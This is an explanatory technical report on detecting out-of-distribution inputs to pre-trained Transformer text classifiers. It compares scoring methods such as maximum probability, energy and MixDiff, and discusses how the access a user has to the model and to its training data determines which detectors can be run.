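# Out-of-distribution detection for pre-trained Transformer classifiers under black-box, white-box and open-box access

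## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews labels every text "positive" or "negative". Given the abstract of a patent for a heat exchanger, it might output "positive" with a probability of 95%, even though neither label fits. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks, so that the surrounding system can withhold the label or send the input to a person. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the medical example of a disease absent from the training data, where a missed detection could have serious consequences. Some detectors need only the classifier's outputs, while others also need its weights or its training data.

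### How the classifier works

A text classifier of this kind usually starts from a pre-trained Transformer encoder. A Transformer is a neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. Most later encoders follow the design of *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The smaller BERT model has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, and the larger has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

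Pre-training needs no labels. The BERT team took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, hid some of the tokens, and trained the network to predict them from the text on both sides. RoBERTa, a successor, learned from more text, and ELECTRA, another successor, learned to tell which tokens in a passage had been replaced. Both are common in work on OOD detection. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) use them in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, and also summarise earlier findings that the lower layers of such models mostly encode word forms and syntax, while the upper layers mostly encode meaning.

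To make a classifier, a developer adds one small part. BERT places a special classification token, CLS, in front of every input, and the last layer's vector for that token serves as the representation of the whole text. Only this one vector goes on to the classifier, so it has to carry everything relevant in the input, as *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out. The added part, the classification head, multiplies the vector by a matrix with one row per class. The results are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function then turns logits z into probabilities:

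p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the patent abstract produces a logit of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". The exponentials are 7.39 and 0.37, so the probability of "positive" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37) = 0.95. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one for any input, so with two classes the higher one is always at least 50%.

The head starts out untrained. During fine-tuning, the developer trains the head and encoder together on labelled examples of the task. This takes much less computing than pre-training. Devlin and colleagues report that each of their results takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's AI processors. These classifiers are still useful alongside large language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, treats encoder classifiers as a main family for quick decisions such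 as flagging spam. It gives 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialised models, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model that writes out its answer.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the task data used to train the classifier, and OOD data come from a different one. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) makes explicit that the comparison is with the task data, not the pre-training text. For example, RoBERTa's pre-training text may have included many patents, but a patent is still OOD for a film-review classifier built on RoBERTa.

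The definition is hard to apply directly because researchers have only a sample from the distribution. By convention, they treat the held-out test portion of the training dataset as ID and a different dataset as OOD. The results therefore depend heavily on which dataset they choose as OOD.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) classifies out-of-distribution texts by what has changed from the training data. It divides a text's features into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which have the same distribution for every label. In a film review, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features and "movie" is a background feature. A background shift changes the style, source or domain while the classes stay the same. For example, a film-review classifier might receive book reviews, where people use much the same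 words of praise but write "book" instead of "movie". A semantic shift changes what the input is about, typically by introducing a class that was absent from training, as when a flight-booking assistant gets a request for meal vouchers. Real shifts often mix the two, and the paper classifies each case by whichever dominates.

The patent abstract is a more extreme case than either of these because it belongs to no sentiment task. Arora and colleagues exclude such "task shift" from their study, arguing that users generally know what a system is for. This is a reasonable objection to much of the benchmark literature, which pairs datasets from unrelated tasks, but it is weaker when inputs arrive automatically and no user chooses them.

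Researchers also grade OOD data by its distance from the training data. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines near-OOD data as having the same domain but different classes, and far-OOD data as having a different domain. In its examples, "What is in my bank accounts?" is near-OOD for a classifier of bank customers' requests whose training included "I would like to make a transfer", if balance enquiries were not among its classes, and "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD for a film-review classifier. Book reviews are also far-OOD for a film-review classifier under this definition, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses near and far only to subdivide semantic shifts. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which describes a software library for building text classifiers, uses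 four grades, from unseen classes in a familiar category to computer-generated gibberish.

Results depend heavily on the distance between the ID and OOD data. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) give an example from images in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. For a model trained on 100 classes of animals, plants and objects, the best detectors of the time separated ID images from photographs of house numbers almost perfectly, but did much worse when the OOD images showed ten other classes of animals and vehicles.

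### Different is not the same as wrong

People usually want an OOD detector to guard against wrong answers, but whether an input comes from a different distribution is a separate question from whether the model will misclassify it. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews labelled positive or negative. The model classified 93.8% of the SST-2 test reviews correctly. It also classified 94.4% of Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses correctly, even though these are a background shift from SST-2. A perfect OOD detector would have rejected all the Yelp reviews, though the model classified nearly all of them correctly, and accepted all the SST-2 reviews, including the 6.2% it misclassified.

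In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should reject any input outside the model's scope, which they define as the set of inputs the model classifies correctly, regardless of where the input came from. They add that the boundary of the ID data is often arbitrary. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, but no step marked the point where the images became OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, repeats their conclusion that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for detecting model errors.

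How well OOD status works as a proxy for classifier error depends on the shift. With an unseen class, the classifier cannot be right because the correct label is not on its list, so every OOD input it accepts is an error. With a background shift, the proxy can fail almost completely, as it did on Yelp. In both cases it misses errors on ID inputs, and finding those is called misclassification detection.

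### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector computes an OOD score for each input. Sign conventions vary between papers; here a higher score always means "more likely OOD". *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used one of the simplest scores, the negative of the classifier's highest probability. An input on which the classifier is 95% sure scores −0.95, and one on which it is 55% sure scores −0.55, so the second is more likely OOD by this score. The detector flags every input whose score is above a threshold.

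The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and one that ranks every OOD input above every ID input gets 100%. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three OOD inputs score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The OOD input has the higher score in eight of the nine possible ID-OOD pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%.

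AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of OOD inputs the detector catches against the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability just worked out. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 89% if the top OOD input scored 600 instead of 0.6.

To use a detector, somebody must choose a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 catches all three OOD inputs but wrongly flags one ID input, while a threshold of 0.45 flags no ID input but misses one OOD input. The AUROC is the same for both, so the choice has to be based on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do.

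FPR95 is closer to practice because it fixes an operating point. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. With only three ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be just above 0.4. The detector then also accepts the OOD input at 0.3, one of the three OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 33%. Setting the threshold requires ID examples, which someone using another party's model may not have.

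Metrics with similar names can measure different quantities. Hendrycks and colleagues report FAR95, the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. This reverses the roles of ID and OOD inputs in FPR95. Liu and colleagues use the name FAR@95 for what this report calls FPR95, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable.

### What pre-training changed

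Interest in Transformers as OOD detectors for text largely began with a 2020 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. They trained a range of classifiers on SST-2 and fed them text from five unrelated datasets, including newsgroup posts, image captions and sentences from a translation corpus. They scored every input by the negative of the classifier's highest probability. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five datasets.

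| Classifier | Pre-trained Transformer? | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) on word2vec word vectors | No | 49.3% |
| Bag of words | No | 54.2% |
| Convolutional network on GloVe word vectors | No | 72.5% |
| BERT Large | Yes | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 88.7% |

Some of the older models did worse than guessing on particular datasets. The bag-of-words classifier scored 17% on newsgroup posts, which means it was usually more confident about them than about film reviews. BERT Large and RoBERTa, in the last two rows, have the same AUROC but mean FAR95 values of 30.5% and 43.0%, so comparing models on one measure can miss a large difference.

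All five datasets were far from film reviews, and later work has shown how much that matters. Using the same kind of score on RoBERTa, Arora and colleagues measured an AUROC of 57.5% for Yelp against SST-2, hardly above chance, because the classifier was confident about the Yelp reviews and classified them correctly. The AUROC was 78.9% for news stories from unseen categories.

Uppaal and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make OOD detection worse. They scored inputs by how far their representations lay from those of ID examples. With newsgroup posts as ID data and a set of sentence pairs as OOD data, RoBERTa had an FPR95 of 0% before fine-tuning and 24.8% in its best fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning helped when the OOD data were unseen categories from the same news dataset as the ID data, lowering the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour score from 84.5% to 46.5%. The untuned model separates domains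 well but has not been trained to separate one news category from another (and it cannot do the classification task either). Without fine-tuning, larger models still detect far-OOD text better than near-OOD text, but the gap is smaller. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, had an AUROC of 99.1% on far-OOD text and 89.6% on near-OOD banking requests, again without fine-tuning. The 65-billion-parameter version reached 95.1% on the banking requests.

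Li and colleagues think the problem lies in what the classifier learns, whichever score is used. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs had no reason to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both, so its features and confidence don't measure whether an input is OOD. Their text example is BART, another pre-trained Transformer, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Scores based on its uncertainty had an FPR95 above 92% on two other datasets of sentence pairs. One of those, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so BART may have classified many of the accepted inputs correctly, and the figure overstates the harm. Pre-training also somewhat weakens their argument, since it gives the encoder features that the task alone would not require. Li and colleagues accept that it helps, but in their image experiments a linear classifier trained on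 both in-distribution and OOD examples still had over 5% error on a hard near-OOD set, even with features from the largest pre-trained model. They take this as the minimum error for any detector that uses those features.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) describes detectors for already trained image classifiers as highly effective on far-OOD inputs but still weak on near-OOD ones. For models that generate text, *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) cut FPR95 from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarisation task, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on a translation task.

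## What do black-box, white-box and open-box access mean?

Some OOD detectors, such as the negative of the classifier's highest probability, need only the probabilities that the classifier returns. A nearest-neighbour score needs the model's internal representations and a set of ID examples to compare them with, so someone who has downloaded a classifier without its training data cannot compute it.

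Jelenić and colleagues sort detectors into three classes by the access they need. A black-box method needs only the model's outputs for given inputs, so it can work on a model inside a finished product. A white-box method needs the model's weights and architecture but no data, so it suits a trained model from a third party. An open-box method needs training data, validation data, OOD examples or a change to the training.

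They distinguished these three kinds of access because researchers had largely ignored the differences and compared methods without accounting for the access each one requires. Such comparisons can make a detector look best even though many readers cannot run it. They give the example of the Hugging Face Transformers library, where people share trained models, often without full details of the training. Their experiments compare BLOOD, a white-box method based on how smoothly the layers transform an input, with black-box and other white-box methods. They include open-box results only for reference.

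The open-box class is broad. It includes outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on OOD examples, and temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number before the softmax. Temperature scaling doesn't change the weights, but someone has to choose the number, usually by fitting it on labelled ID validation examples. A team with a validation set but no means of retraining could therefore use temperature scaling but not outlier exposure, even though both are classed as open-box.

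### The same words with other meanings

Other researchers use these terms differently. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) describes black-box, grey-box and white-box versions of an image detector. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms in test-time adaptation, the related task of adjusting a system to new data while it is in use.

| Term | Jelenić and colleagues | Gomes and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
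|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, no data | Logits, plus class centroids from the training set | Probabilities |
| Grey-box | Not used | As black-box, plus gradients with respect to the input | Internal features, but not all the weights |
| White-box | Weights and architecture, no data | Outputs of intermediate layers, plus training-set statistics | Weights, architecture and gradients |
| Open-box | Training data, validation data, OOD examples or a change to training | Not used | Not used |

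The two meanings of "grey-box" are nearly incompatible. Gomes and colleagues make a small change to an image before scoring it, using the gradient with respect to the input, which measures how the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Computing this gradient normally requires the full weights. Someone with grey-box access in Zhang and colleagues' sense can read internal features but cannot compute the gradient.

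The larger disagreement is about data. Even the black-box version of Igeood compares an input's logits with a typical set of logits for each class, which Gomes and colleagues compute from the labelled training set. All three versions are therefore open-box under the definitions of Jelenić and colleagues. They acknowledge in a footnote that the earlier terms describe which parts of the model one can access, while theirs describe the resources a detector requires.

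"Sample-free" also has two meanings. Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, use it to mean having no ID or OOD examples. They note that the original data may be missing because of privacy, its size, companies' reluctance to share it with competitors, or loss. They also rule out altering the model or tuning a detector's settings, since nobody can check the effect without data. Of the earlier detectors they reviewed, only the maximum probability and ODIN with its default settings met these conditions.

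In *ATS*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and colleagues call a detector sample-free if it needs no OOD examples for calibration. But their method first runs training images through the network to record how strongly each layer usually responds. They used 200,000 training images for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Data-free" is therefore a clearer name for what Begon and Geurts mean.

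"Training-free" and "post-hoc" usually mean only that the detector does not change the classifier's weights. *ReMaD* (2026) presents a training-free method for adapting large pre-trained models to new classification tasks, but it assumes that a training set for the new task is available. Hofmann and colleagues count Mahalanobis distance as post-hoc. It measures how far an input's representation lies from the average representation of each class, allowing for the spread of the data. Estimating those averages and that spread requires ID examples.

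Mahalanobis distance requires ID examples as well as the model's weights, because without examples there is nothing to measure the distance from. This requirement is easy to overlook. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024), a paper on medical scans, lists Mahalanobis distance among the methods for cases where the training dataset is unknown but the weights are available. The ID examples can come from outside the training set. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, describe a chest X-ray study that took its estimates from ID validation images.

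### How surveys divide the methods

Several surveys divide detectors by whether they involve training. Lu and colleagues call a method training-driven if it shapes how the model learns, and training-agnostic if it starts from a model that can already do its task. Maximum probability is training-agnostic, and so are Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, even though the latter two use stored information from the training set.

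Hong and colleagues distinguish between reusing the model, retraining it, and training a separate model for detection. They count a method as training only if it uses backpropagation, the gradient calculation by which neural networks learn. A simple classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD representations therefore counts as model reuse, which they describe as "plug-and-play" for any pre-trained model. Fitting that classifier requires OOD examples, which many users don't have.

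Whether a detector requires retraining still matters, because retraining costs money and can lower the classifier's accuracy on its original task. A user who cannot retrain must also accept someone else's training choices. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 image classifiers with the same architecture but different training, and found that a classifier's accuracy did not reliably predict OOD detection performance.

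Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, come closer to separating detectors by the data they need. They study models that learn new classes over time, and sort detectors into training-time, calibration-time and inference-time methods. Calibration-time methods don't change the model but compute statistics from ID data after training. Inference-time methods mostly use only the model's response to the input, although three of them (ReAct, DICE and temperature scaling) also have a calibration component. This scheme shows fairly well which methods need data, but it groups the maximum probability with ASH, which alters the model's activations, and ODIN, which uses gradients. Of these three, a customer of a remote service could compute only the maximum probability.

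*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) divides methods solely by the data available: OOD examples, labelled ID data, or only unlabelled ID data. Maximum probability and Mahalanobis distance both fall into the labelled-ID class, because both start from a classifier trained on labelled data. Once that classifier exists, Mahalanobis distance needs further data but maximum probability does not. This difference matters to someone adding a detector to a finished model, because they must have that data themselves.

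### Model access and data access are separate

These schemes mix two questions, which are how much of the model the detector's builder can see or change, from its output labels to its training, and which examples the builder has. The answers often go together, since a company that trained its own classifier has both the weights and the data, and a customer using a finished product may have neither. But a builder can also have one without the other.

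*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) presents MixDiff, a method designed for models that people can reach only through a remote service. MixDiff mixes the same extra material into the input and into similar ID examples, then compares the model's outputs. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it does need a small set of labelled ID examples for each class. Under the three-way definition, that requirement makes it open-box, the same category as methods that retrain the whole classifier.

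The three classes are useful shorthand for common situations, but they don't fit every method or every user. Suppose one team pays for a remote classifier and has some labelled ID examples, while another has downloaded a classifier's weights but has no examples. The first team can run MixDiff but not BLOOD, and the reverse is true for the second. Their access therefore can't be ranked on a single scale, because neither team can run everything the other can.

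Someone who downloads a model can also have full access to its training data. If the documentation names a public training set such as SST-2, they can download the examples and use them to compute a Mahalanobis distance, even though they had no control over how the model was trained. Knowing that a model is "third-party" therefore isn't enough to tell which detectors will work on it.

Users with access to data may or may not have labels for it. Barkley and Culbertson (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fit a Mahalanobis detector to unlabelled representations, using one overall average instead of one per class. They tested this and a second label-free detector on 59 combinations of pre-trained model and task, and concluded that representations from pre-trained models already contain enough structure for accurate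 detection. MixDiff can also work without labels. In image tests by Lee and colleagues, the version that used unlabelled ID examples had a mean AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 89.9% for the labelled version.

Another source of data is the inputs a system receives once it is in use. Lu and colleagues describe test-time adaptive detectors, which learn from these unlabelled inputs, some by updating the model and others by keeping a memory of past inputs. Almost any user can collect such inputs, but they are a mixture of ID and OOD data in unknown proportions.

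Even examples that a user has labelled carefully may not strictly be ID. Lee and colleagues drew MixDiff's examples from the training portion of each dataset. Someone using another party's sentiment classifier might instead label their own customers' messages, which could differ in style from the unknown training data. The detector's standard of normal would then come from that user's messages, which may be more useful in practice but differs from the target in the published tests.

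Model access and data access interact. Anyone with the weights can in principle retrain the model, but they need data to retrain it usefully and to check that it still works afterwards. Some combinations of the two kinds of access are therefore of little use in practice.

### Labels, probabilities and logits

"Outputs only" covers at least three levels of access: the predicted label, the probabilities, and the logits. The paper on medical scans notes that even the probabilities may be unavailable if a product applies a threshold before showing a result. Such a product may also hide its weights, sometimes deliberately.

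In Lee and colleagues' results, moving from labels to probabilities improved detection the most. They tested MixDiff on five image benchmarks with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. With labels only, MixDiff's best mean AUROC was 63.2%, compared with 49.8% for a random score. With probabilities, MixDiff combined with entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, reached 89.9%. Letting the same combination use the model's last-layer activations raised this only to 90.0%. This last comparison covers one detector on one image model, so it is weak evidence of what other methods could do with activations.

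Converting logits to probabilities loses only their overall level, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2 and −1 give the first class a probability of 0.95, and so do logits of 12 and 9. Scores that depend on the overall level of the logits, such as the maximum logit or the energy score, can separate these two inputs, but scores computed from the probabilities alone cannot.

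The differences between logits survive, because log(p_1 / p_2) = z_1 − z_2. This means that temperature scaling, which Lee and colleagues list as needing logits, is possible with the full set of probabilities. For a temperature T,

exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T) = p_k^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

The right-hand side contains only probabilities. In practice, recovering the difference between the logits from them depends on their precision. If a service rounds them to 1.00 and 0.00, that difference is lost too. If it returns only the top label with its probability, a user has the maximum probability but, with more than two classes, can't compute the entropy.

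### What each method needs

The table lists model access and data access separately. Except for the two methods that involve training, the data column lists the data needed to compute the score once the classifier exists. It leaves out any ID examples used to set the threshold. The last column uses the definitions of Jelenić and colleagues.

The table also lists the number of passes through the model. A forward pass computes the outputs, and a backward pass computes gradients. Extra passes add delay, and a remote service may charge for each one. Zhang and colleagues spent $0.40 to improve accuracy on a commercial image service. The same gain would have cost over $100 with a method that sends many queries per input.

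The counts for Monte Carlo dropout, BLOOD and the ensemble are the settings Jelenić and colleagues used. N is the number of examples MixDiff mixes in, and R is the number of mixing proportions. Lee and colleagues found gains with as few as two extra passes.

| Method | Model access | Data access | Passes per input | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Probabilities | None | 1 forward | Black-box |
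| Entropy | Probabilities | None | 1 forward | Black-box |
| Maximum logit | Logits | None | 1 forward | Black-box |
| Energy | Logits | None | 1 forward | Black-box |
| Temperature scaling | Probabilities or logits | Labelled ID validation set | 1 forward | Open-box |
| MixDiff | Labels, probabilities or logits | A few ID examples per class | 1 + N × R forward | Open-box |
| Igeood, logit version | Logits | Labelled training set | 1 forward | Open-box |
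| Monte Carlo dropout | Weights | None | 30 forward | White-box |
| Gradient norm | Gradients | None | 1 forward, 1 backward | White-box |
| ASH | Activations | None | 1 forward | White-box |
| BLOOD | Weights | None | 1 forward, plus 50 random probes per layer transition | White-box |
| ODIN | Gradients | None with default settings; OOD examples if tuned | 2 forward, 1 backward | White-box or open-box |
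| ReAct | Activations | Unlabelled ID examples | 1 forward | Open-box |
| Nearest neighbours | Activations | Unlabelled ID examples | 1 forward, plus a search | Open-box |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | ID examples, usually labelled | 1 forward | Open-box |
| Ensemble | Training | Labelled training set | 5 forward, one per model | Open-box |
| Outlier exposure | Training | Labelled training set and OOD examples | 1 forward | Open-box |

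## What can be detected from the model's outputs alone?

A classifier's outputs for a single input are enough to compute a usable OOD score, without the model's weights, ID examples or a second forward pass. Four such scores are common, and all assume that a classifier's outputs are less confident or smaller when an input is unfamiliar.

### Four scores from the same logits

Suppose a two-class classifier produces logits of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. The table gives the four scores, computed with natural logarithms, for these logits and for logits of 12 and 10.

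| Score | Formula | Logits (2, 0) | Logits (12, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max_k p_k | −0.881 | −0.881 |
| Entropy | −Σ_k p_k log p_k | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Maximum logit | −max_k z_k | −2 | −12 |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(z_k) | −2.13 | −12.13 |

The two pairs of logits differ only by an added constant, which the softmax removes. Only the maximum logit and the energy therefore differ between the two inputs, and both indicate that the second is far more familiar. Neither score can be computed if the interface returns only probabilities.

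The energy equals the negative maximum logit plus the logarithm of the maximum probability, here −2 + log 0.881 = −2.13. With K classes the maximum probability is at least 1/K, so the energy and the negative maximum logit never differ by more than log K, and they are almost equal when the classifier is confident.

With two classes, maximum probability and entropy rank inputs identically. The two probabilities add up to one, so entropy depends only on the larger one and falls steadily as it rises from 0.5 to 1. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any binary classifier, including those trained on SST-2 film reviews. With three classes, the rankings can differ. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

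Logits carry more information than probabilities, but they don't necessarily make for better detection, because ordinary training does not control the extra information. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026), a paper on models that choose from a list of options, points out that the usual training loss depends only on differences between the logits for the same input. Adding 10 to every logit changes neither the loss nor its gradient. The energy may still separate ID from OOD inputs, but only through regularities that training happens to produce.

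The results of Lee and colleagues fit this account. With a fine-tuned BERT on four datasets of user requests, all four scores had mean AUROCs between 89.36% and 89.44%. With CLIP on their five image benchmarks, entropy reached 89.1%, maximum logit 88.8%, maximum probability 87.5% and energy 87.2%, so a probability score did best and a logit score did worst.

### Overconfidence and ambiguity

The best-known weakness of these scores is that a classifier can be overconfident, giving a high probability to an input that belongs to none of its classes. Lee and colleagues show a photograph of a train that CLIP confidently labels as a bus, because "train" is not among the classes and parts of the picture look like a bus. A threshold on the maximum probability high enough to reject that image would also reject many real buses.

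The softmax makes this easy because it turns small differences in logits into large ratios. As Marín notes, an option only slightly less unsuitable than the others can take most of the probability. A gap of 3 between two logits gave the patent abstract a 95% probability of being "positive". Temperature scaling would lower that figure, but with two classes it doesn't change how inputs rank by maximum probability.

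The other weakness is that the output probabilities can be the same for two different kinds of uncertainty. A sentiment classifier might split its probability evenly on "Beautifully shot, tediously written", an ordinary line in a film review, because the evidence points both ways. It might do the same with a patent abstract because there is no evidence at all. Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and would remain however much the model learned. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. An OOD detector should respond only to epistemic uncertainty, but both inputs have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and therefore the same maximum probability and entropy.

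Logits could in principle separate the review from the patent. If the review had logits of 6 and 6 and the patent 0 and 0, their energies would be −6.69 and −0.69. But the training loss doesn't require strong evidence for both classes to produce two high logits.

Lee and colleagues tested a similar problem by varying the share of ID test images that CLIP misclassifies. Entropy's mean AUROC was 85.7% when CLIP misclassified a quarter of the images and 65.2% when it misclassified all of them. Not all misclassified images are ambiguous, but the drop shows how readily this kind of detector mistakes hard ID inputs for OOD ones.

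### MixDiff: comparing how outputs move

A user who cannot look inside the model can still change the input and see how the output changes. MixDiff does this, on the theory that misleading features are more fragile than genuine ones. If CLIP classifies a photograph of a train as a bus because of a few bus-like details, blending in another picture should weaken that prediction more than it would for a photograph of a real bus.

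The method takes a target input, a base score such as entropy, and a small stock of labelled ID examples. It then works as follows:

1. Run the target through the model and note the predicted class, say "bus".
2. Take the M stored examples of that class, in this case real buses.
3. Mix the target with an auxiliary input, such as a picture of a camel. For images this is a weighted average of the pixels, λ × target + (1 − λ) × auxiliary.
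4. Mix each stored bus with the same camel in the same proportion, and average the model's outputs over the M results.
5. Compute the base score for the mixed target and for the averaged buses, and subtract the second from the first.
6. Repeat with N auxiliary inputs and R proportions, and average the differences.

The final score is

h(target) + γ × (1 / RN) Σ_r Σ_i (s_ir − s*_ir)

where h is the base score, s_ir is the score of the target mixed with auxiliary i in proportion r, s*_ir is the corresponding score for the ID examples, and γ sets the weight of the comparison.

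Suppose the train and a real bus both get a probability of 0.95 for "bus", so maximum probability scores both at −0.95. After mixing with the camel, the train's probability falls to 0.55, while that of the stored buses falls to 0.80. The difference in scores is −0.55 − (−0.80) = 0.25. With γ = 2, the train's final score is −0.95 + 2 × 0.25 = −0.45. A real bus whose probability also falls to 0.80 keeps its score of −0.95, so the detector can separate the two.

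Lee and colleagues also prove that this can work for a linear two-class model, using an approximation that drops the higher-order terms. In that setting, a suitable auxiliary input exists even when the OOD input gets a higher probability than the ID example. This guarantee is limited because a user doesn't know which auxiliary input is suitable and has to average over several.

An ablation that removed parts of the method in turn gives better support for the idea. With entropy as the base score, mixing the target without comparing it to ID examples gave a mean AUROC of 89.0%, no better than plain entropy at 89.1%. Comparing it with random ID examples also gave 89.0%. The full method, which uses ID examples from the predicted class, reached 89.9%, so the gain depends on comparing the target with examples from that class.

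The table shows mean AUROC with and without MixDiff when the model returns logits.

| Base score | Images, alone | Images, with MixDiff | Text, alone | Text, with MixDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 87.5% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| Entropy | 89.1% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| Maximum logit | 88.8% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| Energy | 87.2% | 87.8% | 89.4% | 89.7% |

MixDiff's gains are consistent but small. The image results for the first two rows hardly change when probabilities replace logits, but detection is much weaker with labels alone. The benefit can vanish at a fixed operating point. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, Lee and colleagues report that when a detector catches 95% of OOD images, MixDiff lowers the share of ID images wrongly flagged from 58.8% to 58.4% for entropy but raises it from 65.4% to 65.9% for energy. Choosing a better classifier made far more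 difference. Across four versions of CLIP, the AUROC of plain entropy ranged from 80.2% to 93.4%, while MixDiff added about one point to each.

Text needs a different way of mixing, because averaging two sentences word by word requires access to the model's internal vectors. Lee and colleagues instead joined the auxiliary sentence to the front or back of the target. They tested this on requests to voice assistants, banks and insurers, treating some of the intents (what a user might want) as OOD and fine-tuning BERT on the rest. The improvement was about 0.4 points. All the text tests used logits, so it is unknown how well MixDiff works on text when only probabilities or labels are available. Joining sentences also makes the input longer, which is a problem for documents that already fill the model's input limit.

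MixDiff needs labelled examples and many extra queries to achieve these gains. The image experiments used 15 labelled examples per class, 14 auxiliary inputs and 7 proportions, so each target needed 98 extra queries. The user can run the queries for the ID examples once in advance, but these settings require 15 × 14 × 7 = 1,470 of them per class. For text, Lee and colleagues searched over 5 to 30 examples per class, with up to 58 extra queries per target. They chose among these settings by training additional BERT classifiers on subsets of the known intents, which a customer of a remote service could not do.

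MixDiff also makes adversarial attacks less effective. When an attacker who knew CLIP's weights made tiny changes to the OOD images in another benchmark, CIFAR-10, the AUROC of entropy fell from 89.9% to 13.8%. With MixDiff it fell to 31.8%, which is still much worse than guessing.

### What commercial services return

Research on black-box detection usually assumes that the service returns more than the predicted label. Gomes and colleagues say that commercial machine-learning services give users logits or softmax probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues assume that users receive a probability for every class.

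Services built on large language models often return less. These models write an answer token by token, and some services can report the logarithm of each token's probability. A customer who asks for a one-word label can see how probable that word was. But these probabilities come from a softmax over the model's whole vocabulary, not just the customer's classes, and OpenAI's interface lists at most 20 candidate tokens per position. As with any probabilities, the energy can't be computed from them.

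OpenAI has restricted even this option for its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In a 2026 thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to a reply in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with the first such model, o1-preview. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that both models returned token probabilities with reasoning switched off, but that the list came back empty when the answer had to follow a fixed format. This is a problem for classification, where a fixed format is the natural choice. These are users' accounts, not OpenAI's documentation, and they concern models older than GPT-6.

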